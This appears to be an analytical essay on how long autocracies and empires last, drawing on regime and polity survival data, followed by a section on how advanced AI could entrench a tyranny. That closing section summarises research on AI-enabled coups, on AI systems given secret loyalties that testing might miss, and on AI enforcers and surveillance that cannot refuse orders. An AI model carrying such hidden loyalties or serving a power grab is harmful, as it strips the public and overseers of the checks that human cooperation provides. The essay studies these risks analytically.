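Some autocracies last much longer than 14 years. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) analysed all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that those founded in violent social revolution were especially durable. They averaged nearly 40 years in power, compared with 15 for the others, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II*.

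Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, two members of the team, expanded the argument into a book, *Revolution and Dictatorship*. They count a regime as revolutionary only if a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrew the old regime, broke up its army and police, and tried to remake society by force. Only 20 of 355 autocracies since 1900 qualify. Nazi Germany does not, because Hitler came to office legally and took over a working state. An estimated 71 percent of the revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years, compared with 19 percent of the rest.

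Their explanation begins with weakness. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the major cities. New revolutionary governments nevertheless seize property, attack religion or threaten their neighbours, and so provoke civil war or invasion, as happened after 17 of the 20 revolutions. Some governments lose and disappear, as Hungary's did within months in 1919. Those that win come out of the war much stronger:

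- They have destroyed the landowners, churches and rival parties that could have organised a revolt.
- They have built a new army whose officers belong to the ruling movement. Stalin purged 90 percent of the top military officials in 1937–38, and the army still did not move against him.
- Their leaders have fought a common enemy and regard defection as treason, so they stay together even in a crisis.

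The list includes regimes that collapsed within months, so the result does not come merely from counting survivors. But twenty cases is a small sample, and a movement disciplined enough to win a civil war might have held power for decades even without one. Research on individual rulers offers some support. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell find that leaders who overthrow an entire regime with a strong and loyal coalition are safer from most kinds of forced removal.

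These strengths fade, and unity among the leaders tends to go first, as the founders die and the enemy becomes less frightening. Not every powerful government would start with them. If states created a global authority by treaty, it would have none of them at first, while one that had defeated its rivals in a war might have all three.

### Rivals inside the palace

A dictator depends on people who can remove him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik describes two problems that all dictators face. They must control the population, and they must share power with the allies who help them do it. No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his generals, so if either side cheats, the other's last resort is violence.

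The allies keep the dictator in check by threatening to rebel, but they may be killed if a rebellion fails. If he takes power a little at a time, they may hesitate at each step because they are not sure they would win. After several steps he may be too strong for them to remove. Svolik expects this to be rare, but it happened under Stalin and Saddam Hussein. Regular meetings of a politburo or ruling council make it less likely, because the allies can see early whether the dictator is breaking the bargain.

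Svolik examined how 303 dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out those who died naturally or left under constitutional rules, such as after an election or a vote by a ruling body.

| How the dictator lost power | Dictators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising overthrew him | 32 | 11% |
| He stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
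| An assassin killed him | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

"Insiders" here means anyone from the inner circle, the government or the security forces, not only soldiers. Popular uprisings account for far fewer cases than insiders do, though they are what most people picture when they think of a dictator's fall.

The table counts rulers, though, and a regime can outlast its ruler. In 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev, and the Soviet system carried on. Geddes and colleagues found that dictatorships survive the fall of the dictator about half the time. Rivalry among a regime's insiders therefore protects better against one person ruling forever than against a party or a family doing so.

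### Revolts and hidden discontent

In December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator of Romania, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the streets. But protests spread across the country, and the army stopped using force against the protesters. Soldiers arrested him within three days, and they shot him and his wife after a brief trial.

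An unarmed crowd cannot defeat an army that is willing to keep firing, so the outcome depends on whether the soldiers obey. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2008) compared major violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. There were 323 in total, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that peaceful movements attract more people and give the government less excuse for violence, which makes the government's own supporters, including soldiers and officials, more likely to change sides.

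That advantage has shrunk. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports that the success rate Chenoweth found for nonviolent campaigns averaged more than 50 percent between 1940 and 2010, then dropped markedly from 2010 to 2016. The blog New Savanna (2019) quotes a press account of Chenoweth's work in which the share of protests that won systemic change fell from 70 percent to 30 percent in about twenty years. Chenoweth's later essay, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), attributes the decline to shrewder governments and to changes in the movements' own structure and abilities. The decline may last if governments have learned how to defeat protest, but movements could recover if the problem was their own poor organisation.

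Even the lower rate probably overstates the chances of people under the harshest regimes, because the data include only campaigns that grew large enough to notice. The most effective police states prevent campaigns from forming at all.

The economist Timur Kuran explained why revolts surprise everyone, including the people who take part. In *Now Out of Never* (1991) he argues that people under a repressive government hide what they think, so nobody knows how many others share their discontent. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he or she will join. Kuran illustrates this with a society of ten people whose thresholds, in percent, are:

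0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because 10 percent is not enough to bring in anyone else. If a bad experience with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, that person joins too. The share protesting is then 20 percent, which is enough for the third person to join. That raises it to 30 percent, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

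If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same event would have produced two protesters and no revolution. The two societies would have looked identical from outside beforehand. Kuran thinks this is why the revolutions of 1989 came as a surprise. He cites a survey, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them and only 5 percent said they had expected it.

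This leaves open whether a tyranny would be permanent. A regime that looks unshakeable may be one small event away from collapse, but the argument gives no reason to expect that event to come. A government that keeps people from learning about one another's discontent can stay in power while almost everybody hates it.

### Defeat in war and the death of rulers

Foreign armies seldom bring down ordinary autocracies. Svolik's table includes 16 dictators removed this way. Geddes and colleagues identify just three regimes that fell to foreign occupation alone: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. They count separately the cases in which foreign troops fought alongside a domestic opposition.

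War matters more for the regimes that are hardest to remove from within. 80,000 Hours lists imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the others mentioned earlier among those that lost power through military defeat. Revolutionary regimes rarely suffer coups. Of the 20 on Levitsky and Way's list, 11 had ended by the time they compiled it. Defeat in war was the most common cause, ending four regimes, in Finland, Hungary, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Soldiers at home overthrew two, voters removed two, and three fell in the general collapse of communism around 1990.

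In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 percent of cases. Insiders usually had more to lose from a fight than from agreeing on a successor. Caplan, whose estimates of totalitarian risk came up earlier, considers succession a major weakness of totalitarian regimes, but this record gives less reason to expect it to end them.

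That figure covers only the period soon after the death, and the larger effects can take longer. Succession can end the worst of a tyranny even when the regime remains autocratic. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, the Chinese Communist Party stayed in power, but within a few years Deng Xiaoping had abandoned much of Mao's programme. People then lived far more freely than they had under Mao.

### The Soviet Union

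The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, and for most of that time nearly every way of ending it was blocked. Germany came close to defeating it in 1941. As German armies overran the west of the country, Stalin retreated to his dacha, and when colleagues came to see him uninvited, he seems to have thought they would arrest him. They kept him in charge, and the regime survived. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, no foreign army could expect to conquer it.

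A revolt was unlikely to succeed either. The party had destroyed its rivals by the 1920s, and in 1962 troops shot striking workers in the southern city of Novocherkassk. Insiders could replace the leader but did not want to change the system that gave them their positions.

Competition from outside put slow pressure on the Soviet Union. The Soviet economy fell further behind the West while the government paid for an arms race, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to reform but didn't force them to. Three elderly general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the Politburo then chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev.

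Gorbachev meant to repair the Soviet system. Looser censorship let people discover how many others were dissatisfied, which in Kuran's terms began to push them past their thresholds for open dissent. In 1989 Gorbachev allowed contested elections and did not send troops to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe, and in 1990 the party gave up its legal monopoly on power. When hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, the forces they had ordered to Moscow did not storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed in three days, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

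Anderson, a former Canadian official who reviewed Levitsky and Way's book, recalls that most specialists thought the Soviet regime senile and corrupt, but few had foreseen its complete collapse. He describes the collapse as an unintended result of Gorbachev's reforms, which removed the supports of both the party and the empire. The reforms reopened ways of ending the regime that earlier rulers had closed off, including mass protest and soldiers' refusal to obey orders. Only the leadership could have made that happen, and if it had chosen a different leader in March 1985, the regime might have lasted many more years.

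### North Korea

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, longer than the Soviet regime lasted. Levitsky and Way do not include the country in their list of revolutionary regimes. Soviet occupation authorities put Kim Il Sung in power, although he later gained much the same strengths as revolutionary regimes through war and purges.

Foreign defeat nearly ended his rule after two years. In October 1950, during the Korean War, American and South Korean troops captured Pyongyang, and only a huge Chinese intervention saved the government. Since then, China's protection, North Korean artillery within range of Seoul and, from 2006, nuclear weapons have made another invasion very unlikely.

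In 1956 several senior officials criticised Kim Il Sung at a party meeting, which could have split the elite. He purged them, and nobody in the leadership has openly challenged the family since. His grandson Kim Jong Un had his uncle, Jang Song Thaek, executed in 2013. Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind, in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010), describe how the family buys the elite's loyalty with luxuries and sets several security agencies to watch the army and one another. An officer thinking of disobeying cannot safely find out whether others would join him.

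Ordinary North Koreans face the same difficulty in acting together. The state ranks families by their supposed loyalty, neighbourhood units report on their members, and the authorities may punish relatives for one person's offence. Even extreme hardship does not bring down a government unless people can act together. In the 1990s a famine killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and no mass revolt followed. The Soviet economy never did this badly in the decades before the Soviet Union collapsed.

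South Korea is a very strong outside example for North Koreans because it is richer and free and speaks the same language. More than 30,000 of them have fled there. But the North Korean government jams broadcasts, punishes people for watching foreign films and guards the border, so the example mostly produces refugees rather than opposition. The example also discourages North Korea's rulers from reforming, because if they admitted that the southern system worked better, they would have trouble explaining why there should be two Koreas. East Germany's rulers opened their border in November 1989, and within a year the country had become part of West Germany.

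In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. Neither son liberalized the political system as Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. Markets have grown since the famine of the 1990s, but the rulers have tolerated them without giving up any political control.

North Korea is the present-day regime closest to what people fear from a global tyranny, and even it has depended heavily on other countries to survive. Chinese troops rescued it, and Chinese food and fuel have helped to keep it going, but a world regime would have no outside country to support it.

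### The exits, by how often they mattered

The order below is partly a judgement, because Svolik counts rulers while Geddes and colleagues count regimes, and a single collapse can involve several exits at once, as the Soviet one did. The records also cover a short period. Geddes and colleagues include only regimes that existed at some point between 1946 and 2010. Most of the empires that had lasted for centuries were already gone by then, and 54 dictatorships were still in power in 2010.

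A larger problem is that every regime in these studies had neighbours. A regime that ruled the whole world would face neither foreign armies nor the example of a freer country, and nobody could flee abroad to organise against it. But it would also lack the foreign enemy that has often held ruling groups together. No data can show which effect would be larger.

1. **Elite split.** Insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count, though they often kept the regime.
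2. **Reform from above.** This includes elections that the rulers allow and then lose. It ended most military regimes and a large minority of party regimes, and it led to democracy far more often than force did.
3. **Refusal by soldiers and officials.** None of the studies counts it separately. It belongs above mass revolt because few uprisings succeed without it, and because it can also defeat a coup, as it did in Moscow in 1991.
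4. **Mass revolt.** Uprisings and public pressure together account for about a fifth of the dictators in Svolik's count.
5. **Outside example and competition.** These work through the other exits and tend to do so in waves. Of the 16 communist states that Geddes and colleagues count in 1988, 11 had broken up, merged with a neighbour, democratised or fallen to warlords within a few years.
6. **Foreign defeat.** It is rare overall but has ended several of the most brutal regimes, which few people inside the country could have challenged.
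7. **Succession.** A ruler's death seldom ends a regime directly, but it is often the only chance for a reformer to reach the top.

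## How long states and empires have lasted

The records of modern autocracies span only a few decades, while lock-in is a matter of centuries. In these records, a regime also ends when its basic rules change, even if the state survives. Several researchers have therefore studied *polities*, independent political units such as kingdoms, states and empires. Historians can trace some of these back about 5,000 years.

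### Hazard rates and survival curves

The main tool for this work is *survival analysis*, which engineers also use to study machine failures and doctors use to study patient survival. It starts from the *hazard rate*, which is the yearly chance of ending. Geddes and colleagues calculated this rate for modern autocracies. A *survival curve* shows what share of a group still exists at each age. The area under that curve equals the *mean lifetime*, the average age at which members of the group end.

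A hazard rate can change with age. A person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) points out, so few people live past 100. A radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying this year however old it is. If the hazard is a constant *h* per year, the share of the group that survives to age *t* is

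*S*(*t*) = e<sup>−*ht*</sup>

and the mean lifetime is 1/*h*. Statisticians call this curve exponential. Half the group is gone after about 69 percent of the mean lifetime, because a few very old survivors pull the average up. Under a constant hazard, an empire that has already stood for 500 years has the same prospects as one that has stood for 50.

### The case for a constant hazard

The political scientist Rein Taagepera used historical atlases to measure how the areas of large polities changed over time. His *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) defines a polity's duration as the time it spent above half of its stable maximum size, which leaves out its early growth and the last stage of its decline. The median duration was 130 years, and only about 25 large polities lasted more than two centuries.

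The median lifespan did not change over 5,000 years, although the largest polities grew. Egypt covered about 0.25 million square kilometres when its two kingdoms united, and the British Empire covered 35 million in 1925. Taagepera credits much of this growth to better ways of governing at a distance, such as Persia's relay stations for messengers and, later, the telegraph.

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman took 41 of Taagepera's empires, all from before about 600 CE, and found that their durations fitted an exponential curve with a mean of about 220 years. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the list, so anyone can check the fit by counting:

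| Lasted at least | Empires on the list | Number expected under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 27 | 26 |
| 200 years | 18 | 17 |
| 300 years | 10 | 10 |
| 500 years | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 years | 1 | 0.4 |

The one empire that reached 1,000 years was Elam, in what is now south-western Iran.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found a similar result in a larger sample. The 168 empires it studied lasted a mean of 298 years and a median of 210, and an exponential curve again fit their lifespans well. A statistical test showed no significant departure from the curve, though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove an empire's risk of ending stayed constant as it aged.

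The underlying dates and areas are rough. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) warns that the English-language sources available in the 1970s were very Eurocentric, and that later researchers seem to have reused the lists without checking whether every empire still belongs on them.

### The case that states age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different conclusion by applying survival analysis to two databases of premodern polities, one with 324 states and the other with 291 entries. In both, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off. Because the risk did not keep climbing as it does in people, a few states lasted a very long time.

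The two findings conflict over the first two centuries. If the hazard is constant, a state that reaches its 200th year is as likely to end in that year as it was in its 20th, but if Scheffer and colleagues are right, it is considerably more likely to end.

Arbesman's small sample is one likely reason for the disagreement, since a modest advantage in youth is hard to detect among 41 empires. He also measures duration only from when an empire passes half its maximum size, which leaves out its early years, possibly several generations. Neither reason can explain Ciliberti's result, which comes from a larger sample and ordinary start dates.

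The rules for choosing cases may explain more. Kemp (2024) describes a later version of the 324-state database in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. To qualify as a state, a polity needed institutions that could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. This tends to exclude polities that died with their founders, which makes young states look less likely to end. Ciliberti's list, by contrast, includes the Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's short-lived kingdom in Palmyra. Kemp also left out Elam and the Venetian Empire, two of the five longest-lived entries on Ciliberti's list, because their status or dates were doubtful.

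The evidence for ageing is somewhat stronger for states as historians usually date them, because it comes from more cases and two databases. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* also finds that ancient civilisations tended to survive their early years and end late. But some of the ageing could come from how researchers decided what to count.

### The chance of lasting a thousand years

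A mean lifetime of 220 years implies a constant hazard of 1/220, or about 0.45 percent a year. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is then

e<sup>−1000/220</sup> = e<sup>−4.55</sup> ≈ 0.011

or about 1 percent. The answer depends heavily on how the hazard changes with age, even if the mean lifetime stays at 220 years:

| How the yearly hazard changes | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
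|---|---|---|
| Falls, halving each time the age quadruples | 39% | 5% |
| Stays constant | 63% | 1% |
| Rises steadily from zero for 200 years, then stays level | 83% | 0.1% |
| Keeps rising in proportion to age | 85% | 1 in 11 million |

The hazard that rises and then levels off is a simple approximation of what Scheffer and colleagues found, not their estimate. A state is about ten times less likely to last a thousand years under this pattern than under a constant hazard.

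A falling hazard would be the most worrying case for lock-in. In the example above, a polity that had reached 1,000 years would have a 29 percent chance of lasting another 1,000. A group's hazard can fall even when none of its members becomes more durable. Suppose nine empires in ten have a mean lifetime of 144 years and the tenth has a mean of 900. The overall mean is still 220 years, but now 3.4 percent last for 1,000 years, nearly all of them from the longer-lived tenth. If a future world order belonged to such a longer-lived group, the average for past empires would be a poor guide to how long it would last.

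A polity would have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years only if its risk of collapse averaged about 0.07 percent a year, less than a sixth of the rate in Arbesman's data. Bryan Caplan guesses that, under a single world government, the chance of a thousand-year totalitarian regime would be 25 percent. If only one such regime arose and its risk of collapse were constant, his guess would require that risk to be no more than 0.14 percent a year, under a third of Arbesman's figure. Caplan is therefore assuming that a totalitarian world government would be much less likely to collapse than past empires were. That may be reasonable, since many of those empires had enemies at their borders.

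### What ended them, and whether it took a rival

Kemp has not recorded why each state in this database ended, so nobody can yet use it to count how often each cause was responsible. But individual cases show which causes depended on an outside rival.

Invasion was always a threat, even to empires that dominated their neighbours. The Mongols conquered Song China in 1279, and the Ottomans took Constantinople in 1453.

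Ambitious generals and resentful provinces can start civil wars without foreign help, though foreign powers often join in. The Tang dynasty in China never fully recovered from a rebellion that one of its frontier generals began in 755.

**Fiscal failure** often resulted indirectly from pressure by rivals. Armies were usually the largest expense of premodern states, much of it for defence against other states. When the Vandals captured Carthage in 439, the western Roman government lost the North African taxes that had helped to pay its soldiers. A world state would have no foreign armies to match, though it would still have to pay forces to keep order.

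**Ecological stress** could cause a crisis even without a rival. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 among the Pueblo maize farmers in what is now the south-western United States. In each crisis, population and harvests fell and violence rose, and each recovery was slower than the one before.

These causes also combined. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist on the team that found ageing in states, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes are often "just triggers" and that their effect depends on what is happening inside a society.

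The two statistical results may not apply equally to a world state, because it would have no rivals. Ciliberti attributes the constant hazard to competition, in which an empire gains little lasting safety from age because its rivals keep adapting too. This explanation gives no reason to expect a world state's hazard to stay constant. The causes of ageing that Scheffer and colleagues suggest include growing inequality, institutions that enrich a few at others' expense, and environmental damage, all of which could develop inside a world state.

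The ageing result therefore seems the better guide to a world state, but the team has only suggested these causes and has not tested them. Internal decay may also have been fatal mainly because a neighbour was ready to exploit it. Without neighbours, a decaying regime might last a long time in poor condition, much as North Korea's survived the famine of the 1990s.

### Dynasties and imperial rule in China

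A polity can end without much change in how people live under government. The best-documented example is imperial China, which had emperors, with some long periods of division, from 221 BCE until 1912. These were its main dynasties:

| Dynasty | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Qin | 221–206 BCE | Rebellion |
| Han | 202 BCE–220 CE, with a break | Warlords took power and the last emperor abdicated |
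| Sui | 581–618 | Rebellion after failed wars in Korea |
| Tang | 618–907 | Rebellions, then a warlord seized the throne |
| Song | 960–1279 | Mongol conquest |
| Yuan | 1271–1368 | Rebellion |
| Ming | 1368–1644 | Rebels took Beijing, then the Manchus conquered China |
| Qing | 1644–1912 | Revolution |

Only the Song fell mainly because of foreign conquest, which also contributed to the fall of the Ming. Most of the others were overthrown by people they ruled.

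Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, finds that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two millennia, and that half ended within ten years. Dynasties lasted longer, up to a limit of around 300 years, according to Washington State University. But the imperial system survived for more than 2,100 years. The founder of the Ming dynasty, for example, was a peasant's son who helped drive out the Mongols, then made himself emperor and ruled through ministries and county magistrates much as earlier dynasties had.

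Geddes and colleagues found the same thing on a smaller scale in modern autocracies, where the fall of one regime most often led to another autocracy. For lock-in, the survival of the system matters more than that of a dynasty. Chinese rebels removed ruling families, but for two thousand years none established a lasting alternative to rule by an emperor.

Imperial China was not the kind of entrenched tyranny that people fear from a world government. It was divided for centuries after the Han dynasty, and its officials had limited reach, since one magistrate with a small staff might be responsible for over 100,000 people. The imperial system ended after foreign powers had repeatedly defeated the Qing, at a time when reformers could point to republics and constitutional monarchies abroad. People under a world state would have no such foreign examples, though they might still learn of alternatives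 from history if the authorities allowed it.

China also shows how much the statistics depend on definitions. Taagepera counts successive polities as one if they held much the same territory without a long gap between them, which makes the Qing Empire and today's People's Republic a single polity. Ciliberti's data treat every Chinese dynasty as a separate empire but combine Rome and Byzantium. Neither method measures how long people lived under the same kind of rule.

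### Large empires and a world state

Luke Kemp, who belonged to the team that found ageing in states, expanded the argument in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025). His "Goliaths" are large hierarchies that hold power through violence or the threat of it. He thinks they are fragile, even though their size makes them look invincible. The Tyee (2025) quotes a passage in which Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years and that of "mega-empires", which cover more than a million square kilometres, at 155. Ikenberry's review of the book (2026) lists the causes of collapse that Kemp finds most often: territorial overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership.

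Even if larger empires fall sooner, that is limited evidence that a world state would fall soonest of all, because many of the largest empires also grew very quickly. Taagepera found that polities which expanded faster tended to contract sooner, and the Mongol Empire, which reached 24 million square kilometres, fell apart within a century. Speed of conquest may explain part of the apparent effect of size. A world state that formed slowly and by agreement would differ from the Mongol Empire in this respect, but one that a single country created by sudden conquest might not. A world state would also have no foreign frontier to defend, so overreach would mean something different for it.

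Any estimate for a world state goes beyond the data. Taagepera extended the long trend towards fewer and larger polities, and it reached a single world polity around the year 4000. He warned that "extrapolation is not prediction", and gave the example of Raoul Naroll, an anthropologist who had studied the great empires of the past. In 1967 Naroll wrote that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union broke up 24 years later, and no state that large has existed since.

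History therefore gives some reason to doubt that a global tyranny would be permanent, but its collapse could itself be a catastrophe. Kemp argues that some past collapses left most people better off. Kirkus Reviews' *Goliath's Curse* gives his example of Somalia, which he thinks did better without its dictatorship even while warlords fought for power. Premodern farmers could often feed themselves when a state fell, or move to land that another ruler controlled. But Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse, and his publisher, Penguin (2025), summarises his view as a warning that it would probably be "global, swift and irreversible".

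## What advanced AI and global reach would change

The regimes in these records all had neighbours and needed people to carry out their orders. A world government would have no neighbours, and advanced AI might let a ruler manage without most of those people. Each change would prevent different ways that regimes have fallen in the past, so a tyranny with only one of these advantages could still fall in some of those ways.

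### A world without an outside

The best-known argument about global rule, which does not depend on AI, comes from Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), extracts of which he posted in 2005. He asks whether the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived because something in such regimes makes them fall or because the world was lucky. If they are bound to fall quickly, he reasons, totalitarianism hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk, but if the world was lucky, a later ruler could learn from history and last indefinitely.

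Caplan (2010) describes two ways totalitarian rule has ended. Hitler's regime lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died, because milder people took over. Caplan argues that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power", and that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have kept power by murdering a few million people.

Successors soften partly because true believers give way to cautious opportunists, according to Caplan's comments in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*. The outside world also influences them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) summarises the chapter's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier.

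A totalitarian state could keep its future leaders from seeing any of this, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. If it lets them look, it risks raising another Gorbachev. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals and its officials would have no richer country to envy. Caplan therefore considers "movement in the direction of world government" the great political danger. He considers anything that helps solve the problem of succession the great technological danger.

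Boris Yeltsin's visit to a Texas supermarket in 1989 shows how the outside world can affect a senior communist. The party had already dropped him from its leadership, so the visit did not begin his break with it. "Even the Politburo doesn't have this choice," he said, according to a newspaper account in Econlib's *Tales of Socialism*, and a biographer wrote that he was despondent on the flight afterwards. Two years later he led the resistance to the hardliners' coup.

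North Korea is harder for Caplan's argument to explain. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and has a far richer Korea next door, yet he has so far not softened the regime. A world government would thus remove exposure to freer societies, an influence that mattered a great deal in the Soviet Union but does not seem to work on every successor.

In the Utilitarian Podcast's *Bryan Caplan on open borders, UBI, totalitarianism, AI*, Caplan says that a world government does not have to become totalitarian. His example of permanent tyranny there is Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which has three closed superstates and no world government. By his account, then, the lack of serious outside pressure protects a tyranny, and a few well-armed blocs might achieve that without uniting. He thinks nuclear weapons may already have given the North Korean dictatorship "near immortality".

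Under global rule, there would be no foreign power to defeat the regime. People harmed by a world government's policies also could not escape abroad, or "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out. The regime could still weaken or fall in other ways. Its soldiers could disobey, its leaders could quarrel and die, and the economist Robin Hanson expects any world government to decay for lack of competition. If a global tyranny relied on human enforcers, insiders could overthrow its leaders much as they overthrew most of the dictators in Svolik's data.

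### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Ceaușescu fell in 1989 because his army stopped using force against the crowds. An army of machines might not have stopped.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) work out what follows in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many other people to help or at least to stand aside, and this has protected democracies. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists would remove much of that protection. They identify three dangers:

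- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally instead of to the law. A head of state might do this in the armed forces.
- Somebody could build in a *secret loyalty*, a hidden aim to help one person or group, which ordinary testing might miss.
- A few people could have sole access to the strongest systems, and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into other people's computers.

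*AI-Enabled Coups* is about how a small group might use AI to take power, but the same AI would also help the group keep it. The argument requires AI that can replace most of the people whose cooperation the group would otherwise need, and that reliably serves the group. A coup needs to succeed in only one country, so the argument does not require global rule. Most of the paper is reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, finds this threat convincing but says that little empirical work supports it.

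*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* notes that empires recruited police from a different ethnic group than the people they policed, so that enforcers would feel less sympathy. The essay suggests that autonomous weapons would make such unsympathetic enforcement possible on a large scale, and that a machine secret police would be hard to bribe. States might then be able to ignore mass protests.

A commenter under the essay objects that an army can hold territory only if the inhabitants accept its rule. Insurgents can sabotage mines, railways and power lines faster than any force can guard them, and a modern economy produces very little for a government that everyone resists. Another commenter replies that a ruler whose robots dig the ore and build more robots doesn't need anyone's acceptance. The first commenter grants that robots could hold the mines if the ruler were willing to kill or expel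 everyone nearby, so much depends on how far a ruler would go.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Carvalho (2025), explains why elites might lose their usual reasons for restraint. Throughout history they have needed workers, taxpayers and recruits. Governments built the welfare state partly to prevent revolution by the workers that industry depended on. If AI and robots supplied both production and military strength, elites would have an incentive to undo such reforms, and a general strike would do them little harm. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely bad outcome.

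Rulers' dependence on people would probably end gradually. As long as drones need technicians and power stations need crews, these workers can refuse to work, although a regime needs to win over far fewer technicians than soldiers.

### Surveillance and revolt

In Kuran's model of revolution, people join a protest when they see enough others protesting. A government can keep a protest from growing by finding the first few protesters quickly or frightening them into staying at home.

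China provides the best evidence that AI already helps with this. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

Finding out whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder. Police buy cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though cameras caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used changes in the weather, which police cannot control but which affect how many people go out into the streets. Weather that brought more people out led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

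This is good but indirect evidence that facial recognition reduces protest. The records of unrest come from news reports, so some of the apparent effect might reflect better censorship in the same places. The study also measures local protests, none of which threatened the Communist Party's rule.

Companies that won facial-recognition contracts produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, some of it for commercial customers. This weakens Caplan's dilemma, which depends on a closed and repressive state falling behind its rivals. At least in this industry, the demand for repression helped Chinese companies advance.

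Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they received digital surveillance systems, and found that arrests of political activists rose and spending on public goods fell. Xu argues that a government has to keep the whole population fairly content when it can't tell its enemies from everyone else, and that surveillance lets it arrest those enemies instead.

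China's surveillance cameras did not prevent the country's largest protests of recent years. In November 2022 a fire in Urumqi killed ten people, and many blamed the city's pandemic restrictions for trapping them. Within days, crowds gathered in cities across the country. Police later used phone records to trace protesters, but the government also dropped most of the restrictions in December. Nearly everyone had lived under the restrictions and already knew that others hated them. Surveillance seems to work better against grievances that people hold in private, because they must first discover that others share them.

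More capable AI could watch people much more closely. 80,000 Hours lists advanced lie detection among the tools that could expose conspirators, though it adds that new technology could also help resistance movements share information. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an extreme case in which every person has a full-time AI watcher as capable as a human. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, one watcher would cost about $87,600 a year, and watching 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year, roughly six times current annual world output.

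The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years, the cost would fall to $120 trillion at the slowest rate, which is still unaffordable, or to $2.4 trillion at the fastest, about twice the cost of Bostrom's freedom tags. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AI to make the world much richer. But they doubt that a regime would need monitoring this extensive, because a cheaper system could check for weapons and ignore almost everything else.

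### Goals that outlive the ruler

Of the ways a dictatorship can end, Caplan most wants to preserve succession. Longer lives for dictators would delay it only slightly. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, because most dictators lose power before age becomes a problem.

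*AGI and Lock-in* assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but it doesn't claim that anyone will build them.

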